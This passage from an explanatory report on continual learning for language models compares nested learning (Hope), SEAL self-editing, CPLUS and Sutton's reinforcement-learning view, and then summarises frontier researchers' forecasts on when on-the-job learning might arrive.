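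Liu asked whether anyone had solved continual learning. Of his three requirements for human-level learning (gathering its own data, identifying the problem, and learning without overwriting), Hope's experiments address only the third, because people chose the task and prepared the material in all of them. Liu also warned that a model with several learning systems running in parallel becomes very hard to control, because nobody can tell which part is making the mistakes. If the finance manager's assistant went back to the January quarter, the cause might be a recent update to a fast block or something learned long ago in a slow one, and each would need a different fix.

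### An old idea and a small model

Liu's remark that the idea was already around challenges Google's claim of novelty, and he is largely right on that point. The paper cites 1987 work on fast and slow weights and a 1993 network designed to modify itself. Behrouz told Labenz that he had seen such comments and thought they misunderstood the aim. He said the group had included familiar concepts on purpose, to show that a single framework covers them all.

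The age of an idea is only weak evidence against it. Decades of research on fast weights have not produced a machine that learns on the job, but for most of that time nobody could try the idea on a capable language model. An old idea could even weaken premise 4, because if the right method is already in the literature, researchers need to develop it rather than discover it.

Liu's other remark, that nested learning probably just makes a model forget a little less, is a stronger objection to the proposal as an answer to Patel because it concerns what the method is for. Transformer similarly points out that Google's benchmarks didn't test whether Hope could acquire new skills in real-world settings. The translation experiment is a partial exception, since translating Manchu is a skill, but the model learned it from prepared texts rather than by translating and getting feedback from readers.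 Higher scores on the same tests from a larger Hope would not answer this objection.

The objection that Hope was tested at too small a scale to judge is about the evidence, and a larger run could answer it. Transformer quoted Paxton's remark about toy tasks alongside a comparison of Hope's 1.3 billion weights with an estimated trillion in Google's Gemini 3 Pro. That comparison leaves out the Llama version with 8 billion weights, which was used for the continual-learning tests. Paxton himself gave a different reason, writing that this was a theory paper and that transformers keep improving, partly because they scale extremely well. He discussed Hope's language-modelling and long-context results but not the tests on Llama.

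In the published results, Hope's lead over the transformer in average score grew from 2.2 points at 760 million weights to 4.7 points at 1.3 billion, and its lead over Titans grew from 0.6 to 1.2. But the larger models also trained on more than three times as much text, and two sizes are too few to show that the trend would continue in a model hundreds of times larger.

Labenz finds the same immaturity encouraging. Developers have spent years tuning transformers, while Behrouz said he had not yet studied how the step size affects each block. Labenz reasons that if an untuned design already competes with a transformer, the concept must be good. That is a fair reason to fund a larger training run, but it can't replace one, because many designs that do well at around a billion weights never become the basis of a commercial model.

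Some early criticism was based on even less evidence. In a forum thread also titled *Introducing Nested Learning*, a pseudonymous poster who had read the short conference version by Behrouz and colleagues called the work "a small incremental improvement" with few results and a lot of sensationalism. The poster noted that the promised appendix of further results wasn't out yet. The complaint about thin evidence was reasonable at the time, and the December version partly addresses it.

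### Replication and sleep

Independent evidence is still scarce. In *HOPE*, a developer writing as smallhours19 describes an unofficial reconstruction of Hope and states that no official code or weights exist. The reconstructed model has 30.6 million weights and blocks that update at three speeds, and it takes about seven hours to train on one graphics processor. In 40 trials, it predicted a planted passage much better than a control did, and it kept working on texts four times as long as its training texts. To keep the model stable, the developer had to add mechanisms that the paper doesn't mention. The project shows that an outsider can build Hope from the published description and that its memory works within a text. The developer did not repeat the tests on Llama, so the claims about continual learning still rest on the original group's results.

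The term "nested learning" has also spread to systems that work quite differently. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) describes AI agents with two stores of past prompts and responses, one for recent exchanges and another for frequent or important ones. The system found a reusable answer for 47.7 per cent of 310 test prompts. Reusing answers saves computation, but the model's weights stay frozen, so the system relies on saved notes and provides no evidence about Hope.

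Behrouz's own, more substantial follow-up, *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), adds a phase in which the model takes no input and reorganises what it has learned. Hope relies on ordinary backpropagation to get knowledge into its slower blocks, while the new method has a dedicated step for moving it there. Behrouz explained the basic idea to Labenz with two copies of a model. The first copy has new knowledge in its fast block. The researchers clear the fast block of the second copy, then train its slow block until the second copy's outputs match those of the first. The slow block now holds what the fast block had learned. The full method also adds weights to make room for the new knowledge.

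This closely resembles the sleep-like step that Karpathy had said language models lack. In a second stage, which the paper calls dreaming, the model generates training material and learns from it. The paper reports consistent gains in long-context understanding, taking in new knowledge, reasoning from a few examples and continual learning. Dreaming partly meets Liu's first requirement, since the model produces some of its own training data. But it produces that data from what it has already received, whereas Liu asked for a system that gathers data from new experience.

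## Self-editing: models that write their own training data

SEAL has a language model write its own training material, whereas people prepared that material in the experiments on memory layers and nested learning. Students often remember a chapter better when they rewrite it as notes than when they only reread it, and Zweiger and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to teach a model to write notes that are worth training on. They released the paper in June 2025, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted it for its main track that year.

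### From a passage to a test question

Suppose the finance manager's firm has a handbook with a paragraph explaining that its financial year begins in April. The paragraph is invented, but SEAL would handle it like this:

1. The model reads the paragraph with an instruction to list its implications. It writes lines such as "The first quarter runs from April to June" and "August falls in the second quarter". These lines are the self-edit.
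2. Software turns the lines into short training documents and fine-tunes the model on them and the paragraph, using a LoRA adapter.
3. The software removes the paragraph from the context window and asks the model questions about it, such as which quarter includes May.
4. A grader compares the model's answers with reference answers that came with the paragraph.

Writing the self-edit and training on it make up the inner loop. In symbols,

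θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

where θ stands for the weights before the update, SE for the self-edit, SFT for supervised fine-tuning (training the model to reproduce given text) and θ′ for the weights afterwards.

The outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five. Fine-tuning gives slightly different results each time, so the software tries each self-edit three times and keeps the one with the best average test score. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the 50 winners, which makes it more likely to write notes like them. The update follows

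Δθ ∝ Σ r ∇ log p<sub>θ</sub>(SE | C)

where C is the passage, p<sub>θ</sub>(SE | C) is the probability that the model writes that self-edit after reading it, and r is 1 for a winner and 0 for the rest. The losers drop out of the sum, so this form of reinforcement learning amounts to fine-tuning on the winners. Zweiger and colleagues also tried two more elaborate algorithms, PPO and GRPO, but found the training unstable.

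The software discards the trial updates, so the outer loop makes the model better at writing notes but isn't meant to store what the 50 passages said. To learn a new paragraph after release, the model would run the inner loop and keep the update.

### How much the notes helped

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model with about 7 billion weights, and passages from SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia extracts with questions and answers. After two rounds of the outer loop, the researchers tested the model on 200 new passages with 974 questions. They either trained it on one passage at a time, starting afresh for each, or on all 200 together. These are the scores from the June version of the paper, without the passage in view:

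| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, which fits Jessy Lin's point that a model needs to see a fact in several wordings. The comparison with GPT-4.1, a much larger model from OpenAI, attracted the most attention. In a presentation with colleagues to the software company Arize, Zweiger interpreted the result as a sign that the model taught itself better than GPT-4.1 taught it.

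The evidence for that is thin. SEAL's lead of 0.7 points in the single-passage test amounts to about seven questions out of 974. Its lead was larger with 200 passages, but SLT Creative's *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)* (2025), a summary page updated that October, gives different scores for the 200-passage test, with GPT-4.1's notes ahead by 59.4 per cent to 58.2. Those figures probably come from the team's revised paper, released in September. GPT-4.1 also had no training in writing notes for this model, so it is respectable but not very surprising that a small model roughly matched it after such training.

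An appendix to the June paper complicates the result further. The researchers repeated the single-passage test with four other instructions for writing the self-edit.

| Instruction | Before the outer loop | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| List several implications | 39.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% |
| Write a long list of implications | 49.3% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| Write a very long list of implications | 45.0% | 51.5% | 52.1% |
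| Rewrite the passage in a few different ways | 49.4% | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| Rewrite it as questions and answers | 37.3% | 42.8% | 48.7% |

Asking the untrained model to rewrite the passage worked better than asking for implications and then running two rounds of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning still improved results with every instruction, by 2.5 to 11.4 points, so it does teach the model something. It may partly teach the model to write more, since the researchers noticed that training made one example self-edit much longer. But length can't explain the whole improvement, because the untrained model did worse when asked for a very long list than for a long one.

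The table of main results has no score for a frozen model with the passage in its context window. The researchers chose SQuAD because Qwen can already understand such passages when they are in context, so a frozen copy given the passage would presumably score far above 47 per cent. A firm that only wants its assistant to answer questions about a handbook would do better with retrieval.

### Settings for eight puzzles

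The other experiment used ARC puzzles and a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Here the self-edit is a short form rather than notes. The model fills in which ready-made transformations to apply to the puzzle's examples, what learning rate to use, how many times to go through the examples, and whether to train on all the text or only on the answers. Software then fine-tunes the model on each puzzle separately, using the method Akyürek and colleagues had developed.

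Most ARC puzzles are too hard for a model this small. Zweiger and colleagues therefore chose puzzles that the model could solve after fine-tuning with good settings, 11 for training and 8 for testing. The model proposed 15 combinations of settings for each training puzzle, and the outer loop reinforced those that led to the right answer. The model then proposed five combinations for each test puzzle, or 40 in all.

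SEAL's settings led to a correct answer in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5 per cent). Without the outer loop, the same model succeeded in 8 (20 per cent). With the examples in its context window and no fine-tuning, it solved none. Settings chosen by people scored 100 per cent, but the selection of puzzles nearly guaranteed that result.

The improvement from 20 to 72.5 per cent is large, though it rests on only eight puzzles. It is also unclear how much the model learned to adapt its training configuration to each puzzle. Akyürek and colleagues had used one configuration for every puzzle, and Zweiger and colleagues mention this to explain why they needed so few training examples to learn "a fixed self-edit". A model that had learned to choose the same good configuration every time could have scored 100 per cent. An engineer can find such a configuration by trial and error, so learning one is still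 some way from noticing what a particular task demands, as a worker does.

### Forgetting and cost

In the single-passage test, the model started afresh for each passage, but an assistant that kept its lessons would have to add each one to those before it. So Zweiger and colleagues also gave the model eight passages in a row, updated it after each, and retested it on the earlier ones. Its scores on earlier passages fell gradually as the updates accumulated, but did not collapse. Pari told Arize this was like cramming for a test and forgetting what you studied yesterday.

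The team had not tried to prevent forgetting and described the test as a baseline. They suggest penalizing self-edits that damage earlier knowledge. Pari told VentureBeat that reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, the method SEAL's inner loop uses. Even so, eight paragraphs is a very small workload, and an assistant might receive that many corrections in a week.

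Each trial of a self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, because it involves fine-tuning a model and then testing it. One round of the outer loop tries five self-edits for each of 50 passages and repeats each trial three times, for a total of 750 trials. This took about six hours on two of Nvidia's H100 processors. A developer could do most of this computation once, before release, since a trained model can write a self-edit without comparing five candidates. Each customer's updates would still need a separate fine-tuning run and a separate copy of the changed weights.

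Pari's answer, in a VentureBeat interview, was to collect data for a few hours or a day and update the model on a schedule. That resembles the daily fine-tuning runs in Kokotajlo's *AI 2027*, though for a single firm. He also advised companies to keep facts that change in a retrieval system and update the weights only with lasting knowledge that shapes behaviour, such as a company's software framework or a user's preferences. This is sensible advice, but the experiment on text measured only recall of facts, not changes in behaviour.

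### What its authors and others concluded

SEAL's lead authors are more cautious than much of the publicity. Pari told The Brighter Side of News, in *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes*, that the work "does not solve continual learning or eliminate catastrophic forgetting" but offers "a concrete path" towards models that keep learning after their initial training. Zweiger said in MIT News' *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* that "fully deployed self-adapting models are still far off". He hoped such systems could eventually help with scientific research, where he sees models' inability to update themselves as a key barrier.

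These direct verdicts support Patel's third premise as of 2025. They bear less on his fourth, because neither researcher said how many years "far off" meant or mentioned AGI.

In VentureBeat's October 2025 article *Self-improving language models are becoming reality with MIT's updated SEAL*, Pari said that larger models were better at adapting themselves, as experiments in the revised paper showed, and that a few steps of reinforcement learning were enough for a measurable gain. But he called SEAL "an initial work" that "requires much more testing", and said that the team had not yet tried transferring the skill to entirely new domains or model designs. Updating weights during use would also need new computing infrastructure.

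*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, gives the clearest assessment by outside researchers. It defines a self-edit as any executable procedure by which a system changes itself to do better at a task. In principle, this could be arbitrary code that gathers new data or rewrites the software around the model. SEAL covers a constrained version, in which the model can choose only training data and settings for an update method that people have fixed. The study works within the same limits, so its assessment is more a description of how much remains to be explored than a criticism.

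Lin's general view of the field is less favourable to SEAL, though she did not offer it as a verdict on SEAL itself. SEAL's experiment on text automates generalization from stated facts, which she considers the well-understood part of the problem.

### The missing answer key

Self-editing is close to what Patel imagined in June 2025, a model that turns his general remarks into practice problems and trains on them. SEAL shows that writing the training data is easier than he might have feared. With a one-sentence instruction and no special training, a fairly small model wrote study material that raised its score from 33.5 to 49.4 per cent. The outer loop then improved the writing further. If producing the training data had been the main obstacle, these results would count against premise 3.

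It is hard to know whether the training worked. In the outer loop, every passage came with questions and reference answers, and every puzzle came with its solution. After release, SEAL can write a self-edit and train on it without an answer key, but then there is no way to tell whether the update made it better or worse. Pari says that SEAL can learn to adapt wherever a task has a "computable reward". Patel's objection was that his editors had learned without anyone constructing such a reward.

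Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own test questions while the passage is still in view. This would probably work for the handbook, because the paragraph contains the answers. The model could write a question about which month the financial year begins in, copy the answer from the paragraph, and then be tested without the paragraph in view.

But suppose the finance manager says that the directors found the last report hard to follow. The assistant could write ten shorter versions and train on the clearest, but it couldn't tell from her remark which one the directors would find clear. A test it wrote for itself would measure its own idea of clarity, which may have been the problem. This is Greenblatt's problem of poor self-verification. Zweiger and colleagues similarly criticize methods in which a model rewards itself, which they consider limited by the model's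 current ability to evaluate. Their proposed remedy avoids that limit only when the source material determines the answers.

A firm could compute a reward from its ordinary records, such as how much of each draft the manager leaves unchanged. But the outer loop would use up this feedback very quickly, because no manager will read 750 drafts to help determine which notes the assistant should keep. The developer would have to train the note-writing skill beforehand, on tasks with known answers, and hope that it carried over to the manager's office. Pari's team had not tested that kind of transfer.

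Zweiger and colleagues describe the goal Patel has in mind. They imagine an agent that develops through experience by writing a self-edit after each interaction, with less need for repeated supervision. Their experiments show a way to make such an update, but the agent would still need to work out what to learn from the interaction.

### Successors in 2026

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies* follows up on the finding that the instruction matters so much. In SEAL, people write the template that tells the model what kind of notes to produce. The new study has Qwen3-8B write its own templates and trains it on the results. This removes one human decision, but the study still uses SQuAD, where every passage has an answer key. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) also builds on this work and aims to continually take in knowledge from the context.

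*Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (Cho, Chunara and Cha, 2026) addresses forgetting. Its method, CPLUS, also has the model generate data, but uses the data to protect old knowledge. Before the model trains on anything new, a frozen copy of it takes a few saved examples of earlier work, generates more inputs like them, and records its own answers. During training, CPLUS checks each proposed weight change against these answers and scales down the changes that conflict with them.

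In the earlier three-weight example, probes of task A would show that lowering the shared weight w spoils task A's answer. The method would then shrink the change to w and rely mostly on changing b, which is roughly how the model could get both tasks right. Cho and colleagues found that the model kept more of its earlier behaviour with this method than when they used the same probes for replay.

In the reported tests of five language models on four benchmarks, CPLUS learned the new material while forgetting less than existing methods, especially when few old examples were available. It also reduced forgetting on benchmarks not used in training. Within the Qwen3 family, CPLUS recovered a larger share of what ordinary fine-tuning made the models forget as model size increased, which is encouraging for using such methods at commercial scale.

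CPLUS doesn't need correct answers for the old material, because it aims to keep the model behaving as it did before. It can therefore also preserve the model's mistakes. If the assistant has always written reports that the directors find hard to follow, its past reports are no guide to writing better ones.

*Learning through Discernment* (2026) comes closer to Patel's question. It examines when a small language model learns from user feedback on the job and when it gets worse. The study combines continual learning with learning from human feedback and self-training. Its division into day and night resembles a theory of memory in which the brain learns quickly during experience and consolidates the lessons offline. The closest related work it identifies includes systems that learn from implicit signals in past conversations, without reference answers.

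For the finance manager's assistant, one such signal might be whether she forwards a draft or rewrites it. Collecting it would take none of her time. But she might rewrite a good draft because the board had changed its plans that morning, and an assistant that trained on every rewrite would learn from that one too.

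## The reinforcement-learning tradition: learning from experience, not from text

Researchers in reinforcement learning have worked for decades with feedback as ambiguous as the finance manager's rewrites. Such feedback often comes late and reveals little about what went wrong. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work in the field, thinks language models are badly placed to learn from this kind of feedback. Patel wants a language model that keeps learning after release, but Sutton doubts that anyone should start from a language model.

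### Sutton's premises

The case Sutton made to Patel in September 2025 rests on four premises:

- (A) An intelligent system has a goal, something it is trying to bring about in the world. Without one, no action is better or worse than another.
- (B) Real knowledge consists of predictions about what will happen, which the learner can check by acting and watching the result.
- (C) Learning has to continue throughout the system's life, because nobody can teach it in advance about the particular place where it will work.
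- (D) A model trained to imitate text has no such goal and no such check. It learns what a person would say, and nothing in ordinary use tells it whether that was the right thing to say.

Premise C closely matches Patel's claim that most jobs depend on learning on the job. Sutton calls the idea behind it the big world hypothesis. Employees become useful by learning about their own part of the world, including what their particular colleagues like rather than what people like on average. The world is too big for anyone to put all of that into a model beforehand.

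Patel objected most strongly to premise D. He suggested that predicting the next token and adjusting when the prediction is wrong is the kind of learning Sutton wants. Sutton replied that the next token is the model's own action, whereas a prediction about the world would be about what the other person says in response. He added that a language model doesn't change when it gets an unexpected response.

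He is right about a released model, whose weights are frozen. But the training text includes many conversations, and the model learns to predict both sides of them, so it probably does have a prediction of a reply.

Even if all four premises are true, a company could start with a language model and add goals and feedback later. Sutton argues against this from history. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", as The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises it, he argued that the biggest advances came from methods that used massive computation and little built-in human knowledge. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be a mistake in principle but always has been in practice, and speculated that researchers get psychologically locked into it. His favourite example is AlphaZero, which surpassed the Go program AlphaGo by learning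 entirely from its own games. But a board game offers unlimited practice and a clear winner, so AlphaZero's success is weak evidence about office work.

### How a late reward can teach

Patel asked how an AI could learn from something like founding a company, where the payoff may take ten years. Sutton's answer was temporal-difference learning, a method he helped invent. The system learns a value function V, which estimates how much reward it can expect from its present situation, and updates that estimate at every step:

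V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the current situation, s′ the next one, r any reward received in between, γ a discount on later rewards, and α the step size. The expression in brackets measures how much better or worse things look than they did a moment ago.

Suppose the assistant earns a reward of 1 if the directors accept the quarterly report and 0 if they don't, with γ set to 1. It finishes a draft and values its position at 0.4. The manager forwards the draft unchanged, and the assistant values its new position at 0.7. There is no reward yet, so the bracket equals 0 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. With α at 0.1, the assistant raises its estimate for drafts like this one to 0.43, weeks before the directors meet, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that led there.

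If a good draft had to be rewritten because the board changed its plans, the assistant would still lower its estimate of that draft. Such accidents average out over thousands of drafts, but one manager supplies far fewer.

Patel also wondered whether a single number could convey everything a new employee learns. Sutton replied that most of the learning would come from observations other than that number. His ideal agent has a value function, a policy for choosing actions, a way of perceiving its situation, and a model that predicts what will follow from each action. This model learns from everything the agent sees, so the assistant could learn that directors question staff costs whether or not they accept the report. What it learned would be stored directly in its weights.

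When Patel spoke of a future continual-learning agent, Sutton objected that reinforcement-learning agents of this kind already exist. But he also said that researchers have no good automated way to make lessons from one situation carry over well to others. In his view, gradient descent finds a solution to the problems it is trained on but does not favour one that generalises, and catastrophic forgetting is a form of bad generalisation. His position therefore supports Patel's third premise, that no known way of updating weights supplies on-the-job learning, and extends it to Sutton's own field, but gives little indication of how many years a solution will take.

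### The era of experience

Sutton and David Silver, his former doctoral student and the head of reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, set out a broader programme in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025). Sutton presented its ideas in his first large public talk after winning the Turing Award. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute published the talk as *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025).

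Silver and Sutton divide recent AI into three periods. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* lists them as an era of simulation, with systems such as AlphaGo; an era of human data, beginning with GPT-3; and an era of experience, beginning in 2024. Silver and Sutton expect agents in the third era to have one long stream of experience instead of the short, separate conversations today's models have. These agents would act on and observe their surroundings directly, and their rewards would come from what happens there rather than from a person's judgment of an action in advance.

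The finance manager's assistant could learn from a reviewer's rating of a draft's clarity or from whether the directors understand the draft in a meeting. If the reviewer is wrong about what directors find clear, an assistant trained on the ratings would learn the same error.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" gives AlphaProof as its example of the new era. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, learned by submitting attempts to a formal proof checker, which accepts only valid steps. It shows that practice against a reliable check can take a system well beyond the examples people gave it. This method is less useful for a task like writing a quarterly report, which has no such checker. Sutton also distinguished mathematics, which he told Patel is closer to computation and planning, from the physical world, where an agent has to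 learn the consequences of its actions.

### What this implies for the four proposals

Sutton named none of the four proposals in the interview, so his verdict is general. The table's entry for each proposal is an inference from his premises, not something he said.

| Proposal | What fits his premises | What conflicts with them |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time training | The weights change as the model reads, and in Titans they change more when the text is surprising | The model pursues no goal, and the experiments reset the weights after each text |
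| Memory layers | New lessons enter lasting weights with less interference | People choose and paraphrase the facts, and the model never acts on anything |
| Nested learning | Different parts of the model keep updating at different speeds | People prepare the tasks, and the model doesn't learn from the results of its actions |
| SEAL | The model tries out self-edits and gets a reward for those that work | The reward depends on an answer key, and this stage ends before release |

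The conflicts are mostly about what the model learns from. They don't show that a table of memory slots or a chain of fast and slow blocks is a bad way to store what it learns. An agent built to Sutton's specification might use either, because it would also need to learn new things without forgetting old ones.

His reply to Patel about next-token prediction is also somewhat weaker against test-time training. The manager's comments on a draft are the world's response to the model's action, and a model that takes a gradient step on those comments does change when something unexpected happens. It still has no stake in whether the directors accept the report, and premise A would count against it even if the company saved its weights every night.

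### Networks that stop learning

A system that updates throughout its life can gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Researchers call this problem loss of plasticity, and it is distinct from forgetting. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, demonstrated it in image classification and reinforcement learning. As training on changing data continued, standard deep-learning methods got worse at learning until they did no better than a shallow network.

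*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier preprint from the same group, describes the image test, which turned the labelled photographs in ImageNet into a sequence of thousands of learning tasks. The networks learned later tasks less well than earlier ones, sometimes much less well. Forgetting alone would not explain this, because a network that only forgot old tasks would still learn new ones as easily as before.

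This can happen, for example, with a common type of unit that outputs max(0, wx + b), where x is its input and w and b are trainable. Suppose x always lies between 0 and 1, w is 1, and training on some task has pushed b down to −3. The unit now outputs zero for every input. Small changes to w or b leave the output at zero, so the gradient is zero and ordinary training never revives the unit. If this happens to more and more units, the network has fewer left to learn with. Researchers have offered other explanations too. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites work on dormant units and work that attributes the loss to the curvature of the error surface.

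The group's remedy, continual backpropagation, uses gradient descent but also keeps resetting selected units to fresh starting values. It prevented the loss of plasticity in their image experiments and in a preliminary reinforcement-learning experiment.

The tests of the four proposals were probably too short to reveal this problem. An assistant could pass them and still become a poor learner after a year of daily updates. Dohare and colleagues studied other kinds of network, so it is uncertain whether this would happen to a large pretrained language model. Because of their result, the judges in the six-month trial of two assistants would also need to check that the updating copy learns as well in its last month as in its first.

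Shibhansh Dohare, the lead author, thinks public discussion of continual learning is too narrow. He told Transformer that when popular AI commentators post about AI, "they're just thinking of LLMs", while many academics have all AI systems in mind. A robot can encounter far more than a system that deals only in text. Dohare was commenting on the debate, not on any of the proposals, but his remark helps explain why the two sides address different problems. An office assistant that learns its job would answer Patel's objection but leave much of the problem Dohare works on unsolved.

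### Animals and ghosts

Sutton takes animals as his model. In his view, infants wave their arms and move their eyes to find out what happens, and nobody shows them which movements to make. He points out that squirrels don't go to school. He told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language is a thin layer on top.

Patel countered with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on skills such as hunting seals in the Arctic. Seal hunting has too many steps for any one person to reason out, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but considered copying a small addition to trial and error.

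Karpathy (2025) replied within a week in *Animals vs Ghosts*. He observed that researchers at the frontier labs treat "The Bitter Lesson" almost as scripture and assume that language models follow it, so it was awkward that its author rejected these models. His main objection, which he repeated to Patel in *Andrej Karpathy*, was that animals don't start from nothing. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes. It can't have learned that by trial and error, so evolution must have built it in.

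Karpathy calls pretraining on internet text "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for real evolution, which nobody knows how to run. He describes the resulting models as more like ghosts than animals, because they are digital imitations of the people who wrote the text. He thinks developers could make them more animal-like over time. He also suspects that people use reinforcement learning mostly for motor skills, such as throwing, and very little for solving problems.

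His best evidence comes from his own work. At OpenAI, before language models were any good, he worked on an agent meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys more or less at random and so rarely earned a reward that it had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, which already know enough to succeed some of the time. This is a counterexample to the claim that starting from human knowledge always turns out badly, at least at the field's current stage.

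Patel defended Sutton on one point, arguing that DNA is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must mainly supply a way of learning, whereas pretraining supplies knowledge. Karpathy partly agreed, but he thinks pretraining supplies both, because a model that learns to continue patterns in text also acquires general machinery for learning within its context window. He thinks the knowledge may even hinder the model, and he would like to remove much of it and keep the machinery.

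The disagreement is narrower than the discussion of animals suggests. Sutton also wants AI systems to start with inherited knowledge, but he wants that knowledge to come from experience rather than text. One system could learn about the world and then be copied as the starting point for the next. He warned, though, that a system that absorbs what its copies have learned could "lose [its] mind", because the imported material might change it in unwanted ways. That risk is a problem for Patel's idea that pooling what copies learn could quickly produce a superintelligence.

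Karpathy, who expected AGI to take about a decade, agrees with Sutton that continual learning is missing, but not on what to do about it. If Karpathy is right about the starting point, the proposals that add learning to an existing language model at least have a sensible foundation.

### Can a model learn to learn by imitation?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at Astera, made a more technical case against imitation in March 2026. He imagines a transformer trained to predict another program's moves as that program learns the Atari game *Breakout*. The other program, a deep Q-network, starts with random weights and improves over a million rounds of reinforcement learning. Developers then freeze the transformer and let it play. The original program might go on improving for another ten million moves, but Byrnes thinks the transformer wouldn't, and that it wouldn't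 find strategies it had never seen.

The Q-network improves because an algorithm keeps changing its weights. The frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of those changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it runs. An imitator with unlimited computing power could find and run the Q-network's learning algorithm, but a real transformer can at best approximate a few steps of it. According to Byrnes, the only practical way to find out the result of millions of learning steps is to carry them out, and a system that does so is no longer just imitating.

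The same goes for imitating people. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate someone before and after a month of studying category theory, but can't reproduce how that person learned it in a way that would extend to a new field.

He concludes that longer contexts and better notes won't be enough, which supports Patel's second premise. As a test, he proposes training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting several linear-algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that it couldn't solve hard new problems in the subject. To understand eigenvectors, the model would first have to understand matrices, and it would have to work through that whole chain again for each token, in a fixed number of layers. A human student changes as she reads, so she can come to understand a chapter that made no sense to her months earlier.

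A commenter replied that the model could write its own explanations as it went. Each token the model writes is fed back into its first layer, so a conclusion reached in the last layer can become the starting point for the next pass. Reinforcement learning could then teach the model which explanations it can use most easily. Byrnes answered that these notes would amount to more pages of the textbook. The commenter still found the idea plausible, and added that automating AI research might not require learning as deep as a new branch of mathematics. Both views remain predictions, because nobody has run the linear-algebra experiment.

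Another commenter reported a small result against Byrnes. A recurrent network trained to imitate a standard rule for choosing among slot machines over 50 plays kept learning correctly up to the 100th play. But that rule needs only a running tally for each machine, which is much easier to store in activations than a neural network's changing weights.

Byrnes's argument applies only to models with frozen weights. By his definition, a loop in which software gathers data, possibly written by the model itself, and then retrains the weights would count as genuine continual learning. Whether it works is a separate question. His argument therefore doesn't count against SEAL or sparse memory fine-tuning. A commenter mentioned SEAL as one way for models to learn more continuously and saw no contradiction with Byrnes's thesis.

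He is nonetheless pessimistic about such loops for other reasons. He doubts that a closed system of language models could invent useful new concepts and train them into its own weights. When someone pointed to a recent system that seemed to make mathematical progress this way, he replied that it relied on a proof checker, which human mathematicians had managed without for most of history. He left the argument there, saying that time would tell. He gives much less reasoning for this general verdict on models that teach themselves than for his argument about imitation.

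### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Sutton and Byrnes both face the objection that language models no longer learn only by imitation, since developers now add reinforcement learning after pretraining. Patel told Sutton that a model that wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad seems to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case. When a commenter raised the objection with Byrnes, he admitted that he had been sloppy about which models he meant. He then widened his claim, arguing that no training before release, including reinforcement learning, can teach a frozen model to do in its activations what a continual learner does in its weights.

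The objection weakens premise D because reinforcement learning gives a model a goal and a way to check its attempts, at least on tasks with a reliable grader. It doesn't affect premise C if the training stops at release, but neither man gives a reason why a company couldn't continue the training afterwards. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Richard Sutton* similarly argued that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it does not.

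Cole Wyeth, whose own proposal for safe AI relies on faithful imitation of people, has moved towards this view. In an earlier exchange with Byrnes, he wrote that language models wouldn't reach AGI until someone solved efficient continual learning, so he doubted the current approach would scale to superintelligence. After Byrnes's March argument, he still agreed that learning within the context window wouldn't be enough, and said he had argued this as much as almost anyone. But he thought that relying on this argument had made his predictions worse. He now leans weakly towards betting that small changes will suffice, such as cleverer occasional fine-tuning or training a model on its own reasoning.

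SEAL attempts something close to that, though Wyeth didn't name it. He argues from his own forecasting record rather than a new experiment, so his view is weak evidence that the methods work. But it shows that someone can fully accept Patel's second premise and still reject his fourth.

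## Researchers at and around the frontier labs: new algorithms, or scale and longer context

People who build frontier models or follow them closely disagreed about Wyeth's bet on small changes. Karpathy and Sutskever thought on-the-job learning needed algorithms that nobody had yet shown to work. Dario Amodei and Sholto Douglas, both at Anthropic, thought a solution might be close. Nathan Lambert and Zvi Mowshowitz thought AI could advance a long way without the kind of learning Patel had in mind.

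In the statements below, the six researchers give general verdicts and mention none of the four proposals. Four of the six spoke before Nested Learning came out.

| Speaker | Role at the time | Date | General verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Independent newsletter writer | June 2025 | AI can transform the economy without continual learning |
| Nathan Lambert | Researcher at the Allen Institute for AI | August 2025 | Scale and context will produce much the same behaviour |
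| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | August 2025 | The problem may be easier than it seems |
| Andrej Karpathy | Outside the frontier labs, formerly at OpenAI | October 2025 | Tractable, but useful agents need about a decade of work |
| Ilya Sutskever | Head of Safe Superintelligence | November 2025 | 5 to 20 years, depending on better generalization |
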